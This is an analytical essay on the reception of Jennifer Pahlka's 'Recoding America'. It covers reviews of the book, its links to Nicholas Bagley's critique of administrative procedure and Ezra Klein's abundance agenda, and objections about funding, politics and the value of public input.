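# The reception and influence of Jennifer Pahlka's "Recoding America"

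## What the book argues and how reviewers received it

*Recoding America* is a book by Jennifer Pahlka about why American government so often fails to deliver what its laws promise. Metropolitan Books, an imprint of Henry Holt, published it on June 13, 2023. It focuses on implementation, the work of turning a law or policy into a service, payment, permit or system that people can use. Most of its cases concern websites, forms and databases, but they reflect a wider worry about state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. Supporters of "abundance", a political programme to make it easier to build and supply housing, energy, infrastructure and public services, later adopted the book as one of their texts.

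Much of the book draws on Pahlka's own work on government technology, which gives her firsthand knowledge of the subject but also a stake in it. She founded Code for America, a nonprofit that helps public agencies improve their digital services, and spent a year from June 2013 as deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House. There she helped set up the United States Digital Service, a team of technologists who work with federal agencies. In 2020 Governor Gavin Newsom of California made her co-chair of a task force on the state's unemployment insurance system, which the pandemic had overwhelmed.

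### The argument

The trouble starts, on Pahlka's account, with a ranking. In American agencies the people who write policy have the standing, while the people who deliver it come in later, work elsewhere and rarely get a hearing. A programmer who finds that a rule makes no sense on a screen has no easy way to ask its authors what they wanted. In WBUR's *'Recoding America' author Jennifer Pahlka on how we can reshape our government* (2023), a radio interview, she set this against the typical technology company, where designers and programmers hold the power and compliance staff support them. (She added that she has many criticisms of technology companies.)

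"Recoding America" argues that people at the bottom of the hierarchy don't use their own judgment because their careers depend on compliance. As a community college administrator summed up the point in Inside Higher Ed, a bad outcome may lead to an awkward moment at an oversight hearing, but someone can lose a job for departing from procedure. Leah Libresco Sargeant, who reviewed the book for Deseret News, highlighted a bleak example. A manager at the Department of Veterans Affairs insisted that a nearly unusable benefits system had no delay problem, because delay was formally defined as a page taking two minutes to load. He told Pahlka that he had trained his staff to have no opinion on requirements. He said that if someone ordered a concrete boat, they would build one, and nobody could blame them afterwards. Pahlka calls the cumulative effect the "cascade of rigidity", in which an instruction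 that leaves some room for judgment becomes more rigid at each level of the hierarchy because the strict reading is always the safe one.

Rules also accumulate over time. When Pahlka arrived at California's Employment Development Department, its director had just testified that 239,000 unemployment claims were awaiting review. The task force spent seven weeks counting the claims properly and found about 1.2 million. The department's computer systems had been built up in layers since the 1980s, on top of layers of policy dating back to the Social Security Act of 1935. One claims processor still called himself the new guy after 17 years. *Born Under Punchcards*, by the journalist Micah Sifry in The Connector, recounts how the backlog got worse when the state hired five thousand more people, because only veterans could process the difficult claims and they were busy training recruits from an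 800-page manual.

Pahlka then turns to software, first as an example and then as a metaphor. In the Statecraft interview *How to Actually Implement a Policy*, she explains the two main ways of building it. In waterfall development, a team gathers all the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the product, and going back to an earlier stage counts as a failure. Users first try the product at the end. In agile development, the team builds something small, puts it in front of users, measures what happens and revises it, repeatedly. Pahlka likes to quote the writer Clay Shirky, who called the waterfall method "a pledge by all parties not to learn anything" on the job.

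Government purchasing locks agencies into the waterfall method. An agency lists everything it wants and then buys the software much as it might buy office chairs. One state tender listed 6,700 requirements. A contractor can meet every requirement without producing anything a citizen can use, and even a good contractor has no way to decide which ones matter. Pahlka blames this habit for much of the failure of healthcare.gov, the federal insurance site that served eight people on its first day in 2013. Some staff had proposed opening it to a limited group first, but their superiors said this was impossible, so the team tried to cover every unusual case at once. The project also had no product manager, by which Pahlka means someone with the authority to decide what to build, as distinct from a project manager, who gets it built. WBUR's host, citing the book, noted that seven of roughly two million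 federal employees had "product manager" in their job titles between 2015 and 2020.

Pahlka's more ambitious claim is that the whole of government works as a waterfall. Law flows down into regulation, regulation into requirements, and requirements into a form or a website, while almost nothing learned at the bottom flows back up. She therefore argues that agencies should employ their own digital staff, pay long-term teams to keep improving a service (the "product model") instead of making one-off purchases as they do now (the "project model"), and involve implementers while the policy is still a draft. She also wants legislators to remove mandates as well as add them.

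Pahlka can also point to successes. Natalie Kates, who worked on a new Medicare payment scheme for doctors, told WBUR that it took her ten months to publish a single explanatory web page, because a plain summary exposed questions that the 2,000-page policy document had left open. She reduced the definitions of a medical "group" from nine to two after about a hundred hour-long calls. The site opened on schedule in January 2018. Kates was one of Pahlka's sources, so her account confirms the story but is not independent of it.

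### The burial-plot question

One small case appears in all of these steps. In 2013 Code for America began working on access to food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) in California. One of the state's online applications had about 212 questions, including whether the applicant owned a burial plot.

For years Pahlka used the application's question about burial plots in talks as an example of clutter. Then she mentioned it to a federal official she was urging to simplify things, and he turned out to have written the regulation behind it. She told WBUR that he explained that Congress had told the agency to assess applicants' assets, a burial plot is an asset, and he had wanted to be thorough. The people who built the form then copied the item from the regulation, a practice Pahlka calls "policy vomit". No one who worked on the form after that could remove it. A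 consortium of 23 counties ran the application and voted on its contents, so each county could push for what it needed, but no one represented the person filling it in.

California's online application for food stamps did not work on a phone. On a library computer the session expired after half an hour, and the applicant had to start again. Estimates of how long a full application took vary, but both exceed that limit: Fortune (2025) gives 45 minutes, and Anya Schiffrin's *Jennifer Pahlka Calls for Change in How Government Does Tech* (2023) gives 90. Pahlka's colleague Jake Solomon built an alternative that took about seven minutes on a phone. According to Code for America, the share of eligible Californians receiving food stamps rose from 66% in 2014, when it launched its own application service, to 81% in 2022. These are the organisation's own figures and the period includes the pandemic,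 so they don't show how much of the rise came from a better form.

The story is odder than Pahlka's telling suggests, because federal rules mention burial plots mainly to exclude them. New Hampshire DHHS's *Burial Plot (FSM)*, a page from that state's benefits manual, excludes one plot for each member of the household and counts only the value of any extras. State of Connecticut's *Excluded Assets* has the same exemption under the same federal regulation. A family of four would therefore have to own a fifth plot before the answer mattered. By 2018, most California households did not have to meet the asset limit at all, according to LSNC's *CalFresh exclusion of funeral agreement from resources*. A clause that protects poor families had become one more thing for them to declare. This strengthens Pahlka's case that rules become more rigid as they are passed down to the people who carry them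 out, but it is hard to square with the official's explanation, since his regulation does not count an ordinary burial plot as an asset.

WBUR's host, Meghna Chakrabarti, objected that counties answer to taxpayers as well as to applicants, and that taxpayers may reasonably want such information. Another of the questions, for instance, was whether the applicant had traded food stamps for drugs or guns. Pahlka accepted that the underlying rule was fair but doubted that a question on a form enforces it, since people who have broken the rule have good reason to lie.

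### Reviews and endorsements

The trade press liked the book. Publishers Weekly's review (2023) found it "comprehensive and persuasive" three months before publication, and Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and praised its readability. Schiffrin, writing for Tech Policy Press, found both the diagnosis and the solutions persuasive. All three mostly retell Pahlka's cases and take them on trust. Publishers Weekly even makes the small error of crediting her with founding the United States Digital Service, which Statecraft more accurately says she helped to found.

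Publishers choose endorsements to sell copies, so those for *Recoding America* are evidence of little beyond Pahlka's standing among prominent people in technology. Macmillan's page for the book quotes the psychologist Adam Grant as saying that nobody should hold public office without reading it, and includes praise from Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Alphabet, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. The book's own website mixes endorsements with praise from reviews. Its *In the Press* page prints Grant's sentence alongside lines from Schiffrin and Kirkus, and from the journalist Ezra Klein and the law professor Nicholas Bagley, two admirers who later did much more with the book.

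Two favourable reviewers added evidence of their own. The Inside Higher Ed columnist compared the argument with years of experience in public colleges and recognised nearly all of it, including the state bills that say "notwithstanding" because their drafters have lost track of the existing law. This is useful corroboration, though the columnist admits to having already held the same view. Sargeant found outside data from Indiana, which had hired IBM to automate enrolment in food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid. The economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer found that food-stamp enrolment fell by 15% in the first year in the counties that used the new system. This is the closest to a test of anything the reviewers cite, and it supports Pahlka's claim that a badly run system can undo a benefit that the law still grants. It doesn't show whether an in-house team working in small steps would have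 done better, because Indiana did not try that.

In *An Obama Administration Veteran Explains How Government Can Do Better*, a review for The National Book Review, Greg Berman compared the book to Daniel Patrick Moynihan's 1969 account of how a federal anti-poverty effort went wrong. He thought Pahlka was better at diagnosing problems than at prescribing solutions, and he found the technical passages hard to get through. He also noted that her argument would require conservatives to pay for capable public staff, and the left to accept that lawsuits and an insistence on serving everyone equally from the first day can leave an agency unable to serve anyone well.

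Others thought Pahlka had misidentified the obstacle. Mark P. Mills, a senior fellow at the conservative Manhattan Institute, argued in *'Recoding America' Review*, in The Wall Street Journal, that politics obstructs modernisation more than red tape does. He was also puzzled that a book about the digital age mentions artificial intelligence only twice, both times to dismiss its relevance. Anyone who later used the book for AI policy was therefore relying on what it says about institutions. Sifry, writing from the left, also complained about its treatment of politics. He called the book must-reading for anyone who works in government, but thought it avoided discussing the capture of American democracy by the wealthy. He pointed out that old marijuana convictions, one of Pahlka's main examples, became erasable because organisers had won the political fight, and that technologists only made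 erasing them easier. Sifry discloses that he is a friend of Pahlka's and was involved in Code for America's first grant, which is a reason to discount his praise but hardly his criticism.

The most searching review came late, in November 2024, from the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet in Jotwell, an online journal where academics write about recent work they like. She accepts Pahlka's diagnosis but worries mainly about who gets left out. Pahlka recommends launching a programme once it can handle 85% of cases and having staff handle the rest until the software can. Tushnet replies that if a policy works for 90% of people, the other 10% probably share some demographic traits, and that, judging by history, nobody will come back to fix it for them. Pahlka has partly conceded the point. She told Statecraft that a staged launch of healthcare.gov would have kept a small group of eligible immigrants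 off the site at first, and that call centres and in-person help could have enrolled them. But she argues that a system built for everyone at once often serves no one, so people get left out anyway, without a plan to help them. That seems right about healthcare.gov, but it doesn't address what happens a few years later, when the programme works for most voters and the team has moved on. Tushnet's remedy is to make overseers keep asking about the missing 10%.

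Tushnet also thinks Pahlka passes too quickly over the simplest way to shorten a form: stop testing eligibility. The website where Americans ordered free COVID tests, one of the book's model projects, needed almost no information from users because every address qualified. Some of the credit Pahlka gives to good product management may therefore belong to the policy. Tushnet also wishes the book had proposed legal changes. If old categories cause so much of the trouble, new statutes could let regulators merge or abolish them, although other systems depend on those categories and might break. She would like to see someone draft a law that really permitted agile implementation, though she expects it would be painful to watch the courts deal with it.

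## Klein, Bagley and the case against excessive procedure

Bagley (2019) had already argued for the legal changes that Tushnet found missing from *Recoding America*. *The Procedure Fetish*, published three and a half years before the book, criticized the habits of Bagley's own field, administrative law, which governs how agencies make rules and decisions. Republicans in Congress had repeatedly tried to impose more procedure on agencies. One bill, the Regulatory Accountability Act, would have required an oral hearing with cross-examination before any high-impact rule. Democrats objected that such steps would stop agencies from protecting anyone. Bagley, writing for fellow liberals, began by asking why, if that was so, Democrats had not tried to remove some of the procedure already in force, even in 2009 and 2010, when they held both Congress and the White House.

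Bagley uses "proceduralism" to mean the steps that the law forces on an agency before it can act, such as notices, studies, consultations and lawsuits. He accepts that many of these steps do some good. He thinks choosing among them requires balancing efficiency, legal rights and public accountability, and he admits that nobody has good evidence on how most procedures affect that balance. Congress and the president could still rein in an agency that had fewer procedures.

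The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required an agency writing a rule only to announce the subject, take public comments and attach a brief statement of its reasons. In the 1960s and 1970s, young public-interest lawyers suspected regulators of serving the industries they regulated. Having watched the civil rights movement win in court, these lawyers wanted judges to supervise agencies. Conservatives backed them because they feared that regulators would be too zealous. Judges came to require agencies to disclose all their evidence, answer any comment that a court might later think vital, and start again if the final rule strayed too far from the draft. Congress and successive presidents added more requirements. In White House review, about four dozen staff handle between 415 and 831 significant actions a year. About a third of court challenges to agency action succeed on some ground.

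Bagley argues that these procedural burdens favor people who want less government, even though liberals have defended them. The burdens formally apply to deregulation too, and early in Donald Trump's first term, judges repeatedly rebuked agencies for suspending Obama-era rules without following the required steps. But an agency must defend a new rule in court, while it seldom has to justify a decision not to enforce an old one. A company can cite its compliance costs when it sues, whereas drivers who face a slightly higher risk from a weak safety standard may have no right to sue at all. After the Supreme Court rebuked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2007 for refusing to say whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, the Bush administration delayed action until its term ended.

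Bagley addresses contrary evidence in a footnote. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies kept issuing them in large numbers and fairly quickly. Bagley replies that the worry is about the few rules with large economic effects, and that agencies may write many weak rules because they can't get a strong one through. Both points are reasonable, but he has no measurement of his own of how much procedure has slowed these major rules.

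### Legitimacy and capture

Bagley blames liberals' tolerance of excessive procedure on two beliefs that lawyers absorb early: that procedure makes agencies legitimate, and that it keeps powerful interests from taking them over.

Bagley also rejects the legal argument that procedure makes agencies legitimate. On this argument, agencies appear to breach the separation of powers because they write rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them, so careful procedure has to make up for it. Bagley answers that agencies have combined these powers since the first Congress and that nothing in the Constitution forbids it. If something did, he argues, a comment period would not fix the problem. He calls trying to satisfy critics who think the whole arrangement unlawful "a sucker's game", because they will always want one more safeguard.

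Others defend procedure as a source of public trust. Bagley argues that people trust an agency when it seems capable, prompt and fair, and he points to institutions that are exempt from most administrative law. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without inviting public comment, yet in a 2018 poll 63% of Americans viewed it favourably and only 19% unfavourably. Confidence in the armed forces, which are also largely exempt, is consistently high. These examples show that an institution can keep the public's trust without much procedure, but not that the EPA would gain trust by having less of it. Another of his examples, the police, weakens his argument. Police departments also operate under few administrative rules, and Bagley concedes that their legitimacy is in question in minority communities, where people have most reason to want a check on them.

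Bagley's best evidence on trust is the history of a single rule. The Supreme Court had twice told the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers that they were reading the Clean Water Act too broadly, so the agencies set out to define which wetlands it covers. They received more than a million comments and reviewed some 1,200 scientific studies. Their draft covered wetlands within "reasonable proximity" of other protected waters, but they also asked whether a fixed distance would be better. Most commenters on the point found the draft too vague, and the agencies switched to fixed distances. Several states then sued, arguing that the final rule had departed too far from the draft, although many of them had asked for that change. An appeals court blocked the rule nationwide. The Trump administration suspended it, and another court found the suspension unlawful because the administration had skipped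 the comment stage. When Bagley wrote, roughly half the states were under the new rule and half under older ones, seventeen years after the Supreme Court first found the old regulations defective. This is one case, and he chose it for its absurdity, but all that procedure seems unlikely to have raised anyone's confidence in government.

On capture, Bagley argues that procedure gives everyone an equal right to take part, but taking part costs money. He cites a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollutants, in which industry submitted 81% of the comments and public-interest groups 4%. Before the agency published a draft, industry had 170 times as many meetings, letters and calls with it as those groups did. Companies also use the Freedom of Information Act heavily, mostly to study competitors or resell government data, and their requests slow down journalists'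 requests. Bagley also counted challenges to agency rules that ended in reported decisions from the federal courts in Washington, D.C., in 2015 and 2016. Regulated businesses or their trade associations brought 66 of the 106 cases, and public-interest groups took part in 30.

Bagley doesn't mention it, but industry's advantage in these figures appears smallest where the procedure is most formal. Industry outnumbers public-interest groups by 170 to 1 in private contacts, about 20 to 1 in written comments and about 2 to 1 in court, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. Bagley would reply that procedure drives the private lobbying, because an agency that can't depart far from its draft has to settle the terms before publishing one. He may well be right, but cutting back comments and lawsuits without touching the private meetings could still leave industry with a larger share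 of the influence than it has now.

Bagley mainly wants to change the burden of proof, so that lawyers treat new procedures with suspicion and look for old ones to cut. His candidates for cutting include lawsuits that challenge a rule before the agency has enforced it, the practice of striking down a whole rule over any defect, nationwide injunctions, the doctrine that defeated the wetlands rule, and the White House's power to hold rules back. He also mentions replacements that other scholars have proposed, such as subsidies for public-interest groups, limits on how much material a commenter can submit, and a requirement that agencies publish information without waiting for requests.

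### Klein's liberalism that builds

Ezra Klein began instead by asking what liberals wanted to exist. In *How liberalism could dream bigger*, a New York Times column from February 2022, Klein (2022) complained that most liberals can list the programmes they want from government but few can name five technologies it should finance. In May, Klein (2022) turned to the state itself in *What America Needs Is a Liberalism That Builds*, arguing that you can't transform the economy without first transforming the government. The economics writer Ryan Avent immediately objected to the remedy. In *The trouble with supply-side progressivism*, he argued that treating state capacity as an item to move up the Democratic elite's list of priorities was itself a proceduralist way to see the problem.

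Klein interviewed Bagley on The Ezra Klein Show in February 2023, in an episode titled *How Liberals — Yes, Liberals — Are Hobbling Government*. The episode description calls *The Procedure Fetish* "fascinating" and draws on it to describe a liberalism divided between demanding large government action and repeatedly acting to restrain it. The two also discussed whether the Democratic Party has a "lawyer problem" and how government paralysis helps populists like Trump.

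Klein's episode with Pahlka, The New York Times' *The Book I Wish Every Policymaker Would Read* (2023), came out on June 6, 2023, a week before her book went on sale. In his introduction, Klein called it one of the best policy books he had ever read. He said that complaints about bad public services are common, but Pahlka had a deeper theory of why they are bad and how implementation goes wrong. The publisher used the episode's title as a blurb. In December, Klein included the book in his list of "Books That Explain Where We Are in 2023", which the publisher's description also advertises.

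Klein was writing about transforming government a year before he interviewed Pahlka, and he had already adopted Bagley's explanation of why government was slow. This limits how much of his position can be credited to *Recoding America*. Pahlka added a theory of what happens after a law passes.

Klein defended that position most fully in *I want a 'liberalism that builds.' What's wrong with that?* (The New York Times, July 2023), where he answered one critic on the right and one on the left. Reihan Salam of the Manhattan Institute thought the project was politically impossible because public-sector unions and well-off homeowners in Democratic cities would never give up what they had. Klein replied that such demands do change. Berkeley, the first city to mandate single-family zoning, had voted in 2021 to end it, and California had since done much the same statewide. David Dayen of The American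 Prospect thought liberals should use building projects to strengthen unions and community groups. Klein answered that those groups lose power when projects fail, because voters who associate them with delay and overspending will look for alternatives.

Klein's main example was a collapsed section of Interstate 95 in Pennsylvania. Governor Josh Shapiro suspended every state rule that would have delayed the work, and union crews reopened the road within weeks. Klein took this as showing what happens when liberals put more trust in elected politicians and less in regulatory and judicial processes. This is almost exactly Bagley's thesis, though the column names neither him nor Pahlka. The example is weaker evidence than Klein suggests, because rebuilding an existing motorway raises few of the disputes over land and with neighbours that delay a new railway or power line. It does show that a governor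 can set aside a great deal of procedure and benefit politically.

Klein had Pahlka back on The Ezra Klein Show on November 22, 2024, after Trump's re-election, with Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. By then his concern had moved from building to the condition of public institutions. In his introduction, he warned that institutions without well-grounded critics and reformers will get bad ones, and he again recommended the book. According to the Niskanen Center's *Pahlka and Teles on The Ezra Klein Show Podcast* (2024), the guests discussed why agencies put process ahead of outcomes and how a second Trump administration would probably distract from needed institutional reforms.

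### Where Bagley and Pahlka differ

Bagley joined the two arguments himself when he reviewed *Recoding America* for The Atlantic in June 2023. He opened with a story from Michigan, where he had served as chief legal counsel to Governor Gretchen Whitmer. Before the pandemic the state's unemployment agency waited at least ten days before paying a claim, so that it could verify the applicant's work history. In 2020, under pressure from both parties to pay faster, it dropped the wait and relied on an automated system called Fraud Manager to flag suspicious claims. A contractor ran that system and, without the agency's knowledge, had set it to run only in the evenings. While the ten-day wait lasted, this made no difference. Once the agency began paying claims on the day they arrived, the money went out before the software had checked anything. The agency needed more than two months to notice,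 and in that time it paid an estimated $1.5 billion in claims that should have been flagged. (The figure covers claims that deserved a closer look, not proven fraud.)

Bagley finds the story remarkable because it is so typical. He credits Pahlka with explaining that this happens because inspectors general and courts ask whether an agency has followed the prescribed steps, while hardly anyone asks whether the service works. He calls the book "indispensable" and reads it as a call to pare back rigid rules across the whole administrative state, not only in technology. He places Pahlka in a "nascent" movement for state capacity, alongside Klein, Brink Lindsey of the Niskanen Center and Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, both think tanks. He says the movement grew out of concerns about the housing shortage, the land needed for renewable energy and the cost of public transport, to which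 Pahlka adds the dismal state of government technology. Pahlka in turn recommended Bagley's paper in an interview with Signal, *Tech works when it puts people first* (2023). When the host asked about the idea of a procedure fetish, she told listeners who weren't going to read her book to look up the paper.

The Michigan case fits Pahlka's argument much better than Bagley's. It did not involve courts or comment periods. The trouble began when the agency removed a safeguard, the ten-day wait, to move faster, and nobody on its staff knew what else depended on it. Someone relying only on Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* in 2020 might have recommended the same change.

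Pahlka and Bagley differ because they identify different obstacles. Bagley's 2019 article concentrates on procedures that the law imposes on agencies. He largely sets aside the rules that agencies adopt for themselves, because an agency can scrap any that get in its way. In her account of the "cascade of rigidity", Pahlka argues that officials keep such rules because they fear for their careers. Repealing everything on Bagley's list might have saved the wetlands rule, but it would not have given Michigan an employee who knew when the fraud software ran, or allowed California to buy software in small steps. The problems Pahlka describes therefore require changes in management, hiring and purchasing that Bagley's article hardly discusses. He does leave room for such changes, writing that bad decisions come more often from poor leadership, scarce resources or badly trained staff than from skipped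 procedures, and that the cure may be someone who knows about management.

Bagley and Pahlka also address different audiences. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley argues openly as a progressive who wants agencies that can redistribute wealth and restrain corporations. Pahlka presents failed implementation as something both parties would like to avoid. In the review, Bagley accepts this as a starting point, though he agrees with the journalist Jerusalem Demsas that a programme with political enemies tends to get worse technology. Few voters care how agencies carry out policy, so reformers may be able to improve implementation without a fight. He suggests that "maybe the politics will follow" if websites and forms begin to work.

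### What the movement took from the book

The Niskanen Center was interested in state capacity before *Recoding America* was published. Lindsey (2021) had argued in *State Capacity* that the Iraq War, Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and the pandemic had exposed a decline in the American government's ability to do its job, and that this decline put liberal democracy at risk in such a polarised country. The centre gained Pahlka, who became a senior fellow, and a way to talk about the everyday work of agencies. Kabaservice (2023) interviewed her for the centre in *How government can succeed in the digital age, with Jennifer Pahlka*, which appeared the day after Klein's interview and recommended the book in nearly the same words. In September 2026 the centre published a "product at scale" playbook for modernising government technology, and the title suggests that the product model has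 become part of its programme. Because Pahlka works there, this shows her own activity more than her influence on others.

Bagley's phrase "procedure fetish" has spread more widely than his argument, and without that argument it can be applied to almost any complaint about paperwork. *Why Does the U.S. Suck at Building Things?*, a podcast episode from the progressive company Crooked Media, credits him with much of the scholarly work behind the debate. *Rituals over results*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, uses the phrase to mean a belief that perfect procedures can prevent every mistake, and uses that belief to explain why scientists with federal grants spend 44.3% of their research time on grant requirements. Bagley was writing about legitimacy and capture, and about why liberals in particular should stop defending procedural rules.

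Some of the movement's scholars think the problem goes deeper than Bagley allowed. In an essay published by the Niskanen Center for the Law of Abundance project at Johns Hopkins, the political scientists Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes write that Klein and Pahlka "have embraced" his argument, and ask what could replace the lawsuits. They recount Robert Kagan's study of Oakland harbour, which Congress agreed to deepen in 1986. The port proposed to dump the dredged mud in San Francisco Bay, then further out along the coast, then in a river delta, and each change of plan brought new objections or lawsuits. No proceeding found the disposal plans environmentally dangerous. In 1992 the port won permission to put some of the mud in the bay, and it finished the work in 1995.

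Burke and Barnes conclude that no single body had the authority to settle the Oakland dispute. Western European countries often settle such disputes in talks between government, business and labour, but American interest groups are too divided for anyone to bind them all. Americans also distrust officials with unchecked power, which makes lawsuits appealing. If Burke and Barnes are right, abundance liberals must not only cut procedure but also find an authority whose decisions people will accept even when they lose. Pahlka's programme addresses this problem indirectly at best. An agency that runs its services well may earn some trust, but nobody has shown that it would earn enough to settle a dispute like Oakland's.

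Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson gave the movement its name and its best-known book with *Abundance*, published in March 2025. The book calls American shortages of housing, energy and other goods "chosen scarcities", a phrase quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson say the Left should rediscover growth*. According to the host of 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted*, its thesis is that the biggest obstacles to building are legal and procedural, and mostly self-imposed. That thesis is closer to Bagley's subject than to Pahlka's. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Pahlka and Klein three days apart in March 2025, and in Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government (Ep. 238)* (2025) he called himself a big fan of hers. Opponents concede that the vocabulary has caught on. Callaci and Vaheesan begin *Rethinking State Capacity*, a critique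 of the movement, by observing that state capacity is "in vogue".

The clearest institutional product of *Recoding America* is the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that started work in October 2025. It aims to raise $120 million over six years and spend it on building state capacity in the states and in Washington. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, reported that Pahlka leads the fund and sits on its board, and that it has support from both parties. In *Jen Pahlka*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, she said the fund plans to assemble a coalition across ideological lines to modernise how government operates, with competition and experiment among the states to speed up the work. She acknowledged that this would be difficult, noting that New Jersey's unemployment insurance rules run to 7,119 pages and that nearly every policy that works badly has a constituency that benefits from it.

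## Objections: money, politics and the uses of procedure

Bagley and Pahlka trace the government's failures mainly to rules and the habits that grow up around them. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas puts politics first, calling state capacity "downstream of ideological commitments" in a line that Bagley quoted in his review for The Atlantic. In Demsas's view, the American government is capable only when Americans agree on a goal. Bagley applied the idea to unemployment insurance, a programme Republicans dislike. Its technology failed in 2020 partly because the programme had been underfunded for decades, and he called the underfunding "a kind of sabotage".

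Don Moynihan, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, had supported this view with figures before *Recoding America* came out. His *Why is American administrative capacity in decline?*, a response to a column by Klein, described part of the decline as a political choice. Federal employees made up 1.13% of the population in 1967 and 0.64% in 2018. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had one staff member for every 16,000 calls it received, although extra money for the agency would more than pay for itself. The EPA had fewer climate scientists than twenty years earlier. Moynihan held Republicans mostly responsible, but he also faulted Democrats for designing policies while neglecting the agencies that would run them. He contrasted this neglect with the treatment of the military, which both parties support and fund lavishly, and which remains the best in the world.

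Pahlka's four years on the Defense Innovation Board suggest that money and agreement aren't enough to bring about change. She told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that people throughout the Defense Department agree that it isn't working and still can't change it. A special innovation unit had talented staff, the backing of several defence secretaries and some good results, yet she thinks the department as a whole is not meaningfully more agile. She gave food stamps as another example. Around 2012 California had the second-lowest participation rate in the country, while Maine, which had spent orders of magnitude less on its enrolment systems, ranked near the top. She argued that California had "too many resources", which had paid for the endless requirements behind its 212-question form.

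Two states differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, and spending on software is different from spending on staff. An IRS with nobody to answer the phone lacks resources. But California is a difficult case for Demsas, because the state's Democratic leaders had little wish to keep poor people off food stamps, and the form kept them off anyway. Pahlka's reply, as Bagley reports it, fits this sort of case. The question about burial plots was bad implementation, which neither party wanted, and not an attempt to harass applicants or quietly shrink the programme. Institute for Progress' *How to be a policy entrepreneur in the American vetocracy*, a review of the book, adds that reformers can build capacity without waiting for consensus, for example by attaching conditions to federal money for the states or adding reforms to bills that Congress has to pass.

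Other failures are deliberate. When Moynihan and Pahlka appeared together at Harvard, he said that burdens on applicants are often strategic, a way of making policy by other means. He expected new work requirements to create more of them, according to an account by Mert Geyiktepe. A critic of the civic technology movement goes further in the newsletter Making Public Work, arguing that a contractor who builds a well-designed system for checking eligibility may simply be helping policymakers get people off a programme, as they intended. Pahlka's methods can't help in such cases. They worked on California's form because the people in charge didn't want the result it was producing.

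### Who stopped the train?

Construction offers better evidence than websites do, and it supports both camps. Zachary Liscow (2024), who studies the cost of American infrastructure, blames both thin staffing and cumbersome procedure. Agencies have fewer workers for each dollar of work, so they increasingly pay outsiders to plan and manage projects, which is expensive. Permits also take longer now, and lawsuits over them drag on even when they fail. Liscow and Leah Brooks found in earlier work, described by the columnist Matthew Yglesias, that the cost of a mile of highway tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s while construction workers' wages did not rise. They suspect the cause was "citizen voice", meaning that more people had more chances to object, combined with growing wealth, which kept up the demand for roads whatever they cost.

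The quick repair of Interstate 95, which Klein credited largely to suspended rules, also had more than one cause. *The Priority List* (Schleicher, 2025) mentions both the rules that Governor Shapiro set aside and the intense attention that officials gave the project. Officials can give that much attention to only a few projects at a time.

Both sides cite California's high-speed railway, which won approval in 2008 and has yet to carry a passenger. Callaci and Vaheesan say the main obstacles have been too little money and the country's inexperience with such projects. Alexander Mechanick (2026), in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*, blames a tangle of procedural requirements. Each spends only one sentence on the railway. Palladium's *Why America Can't Build* (2022) gives more detail but doesn't settle the argument. When the state began to speed up the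 project, it had ten employees overseeing the most expensive piece of infrastructure in American history. By 2022 half the project still lacked environmental clearance, and the state still had to acquire a tenth of the land. Ten people could hardly have managed the contractors, reviews and land purchases even if the reviews had been short, but a larger staff would still have had to complete the reviews. None of these accounts separates the two causes, so the railway is weak evidence for either side.

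### What procedure protects

Callaci and Vaheesan work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. They accept that some rules are excessive, especially zoning in wealthy suburbs, but mainly argue that officials learn from public input what is going wrong while they can still fix it. During the New Deal, the Department of Agriculture brought hundreds of thousands of rural people into local planning groups. Farmers' cooperatives, with cheap federal credit, built most of the power lines that raised the share of farms with electricity from about one in ten in 1935 to more than nine in ten by the mid-1950s. Robert Moses, who imposed roads on New York, eventually provoked a public revolt and lost his offices.

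This is closer to Pahlka's view than it sounds. She objects to waterfall government because so little feedback from the people at the bottom reaches the top. But she would learn from applicants by watching them struggle with a form, while Callaci and Vaheesan want applicants to have a say in whether the form should exist, which usability testing can't give them.

Callaci and Vaheesan's main modern example supports their case less well. In January 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a ban on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival employer. The FTC received 26,000 comments, more than 25,000 of them in favour, and Callaci and Vaheesan say that the workers' stories helped it write a better rule. A federal judge in Texas then blocked the rule nationwide, holding that the commission had neither the authority nor the evidence for it. Callaci and Vaheesan blame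 hostile judges who treat the Administrative Procedure Act as a licence to reject whatever they dislike. Yet they also defend the Act as a law that makes government better, and Bagley complains that opponents can use it in just this way. Callaci and Vaheesan admit that the five years from their petition to the final rule were far too long, and suspect that the FTC was short of staff.

Mechanick draws the opposite lesson from another FTC rule, which would have made subscriptions easier to cancel. The rule took more than five years and three oral hearings, with cross-examination of witnesses. A court threw it out because the commission had skipped an analysis required at an early stage.

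The two camps also disagree about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of what they build or permit. Callaci and Vaheesan cite an official estimate from 2014 that 95% of the actions it covers qualify for an exemption and only 1% need a full impact statement. The figure counts actions without regard to size, so that 1% could include many of the projects that matter most. Their better argument is that the threat of a full statement leads developers to choose less harmful designs, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of lawsuits. Brookings' *Eight facts about permitting and the clean energy transition* offers some independent support for their view that NEPA isn't the main obstacle to clean energy. It reports that wind and solar developers, when surveyed about why they had cancelled projects, most often cited local ordinances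 or zoning and the difficulty of connecting to the grid, which are also procedural obstacles but not federal ones.

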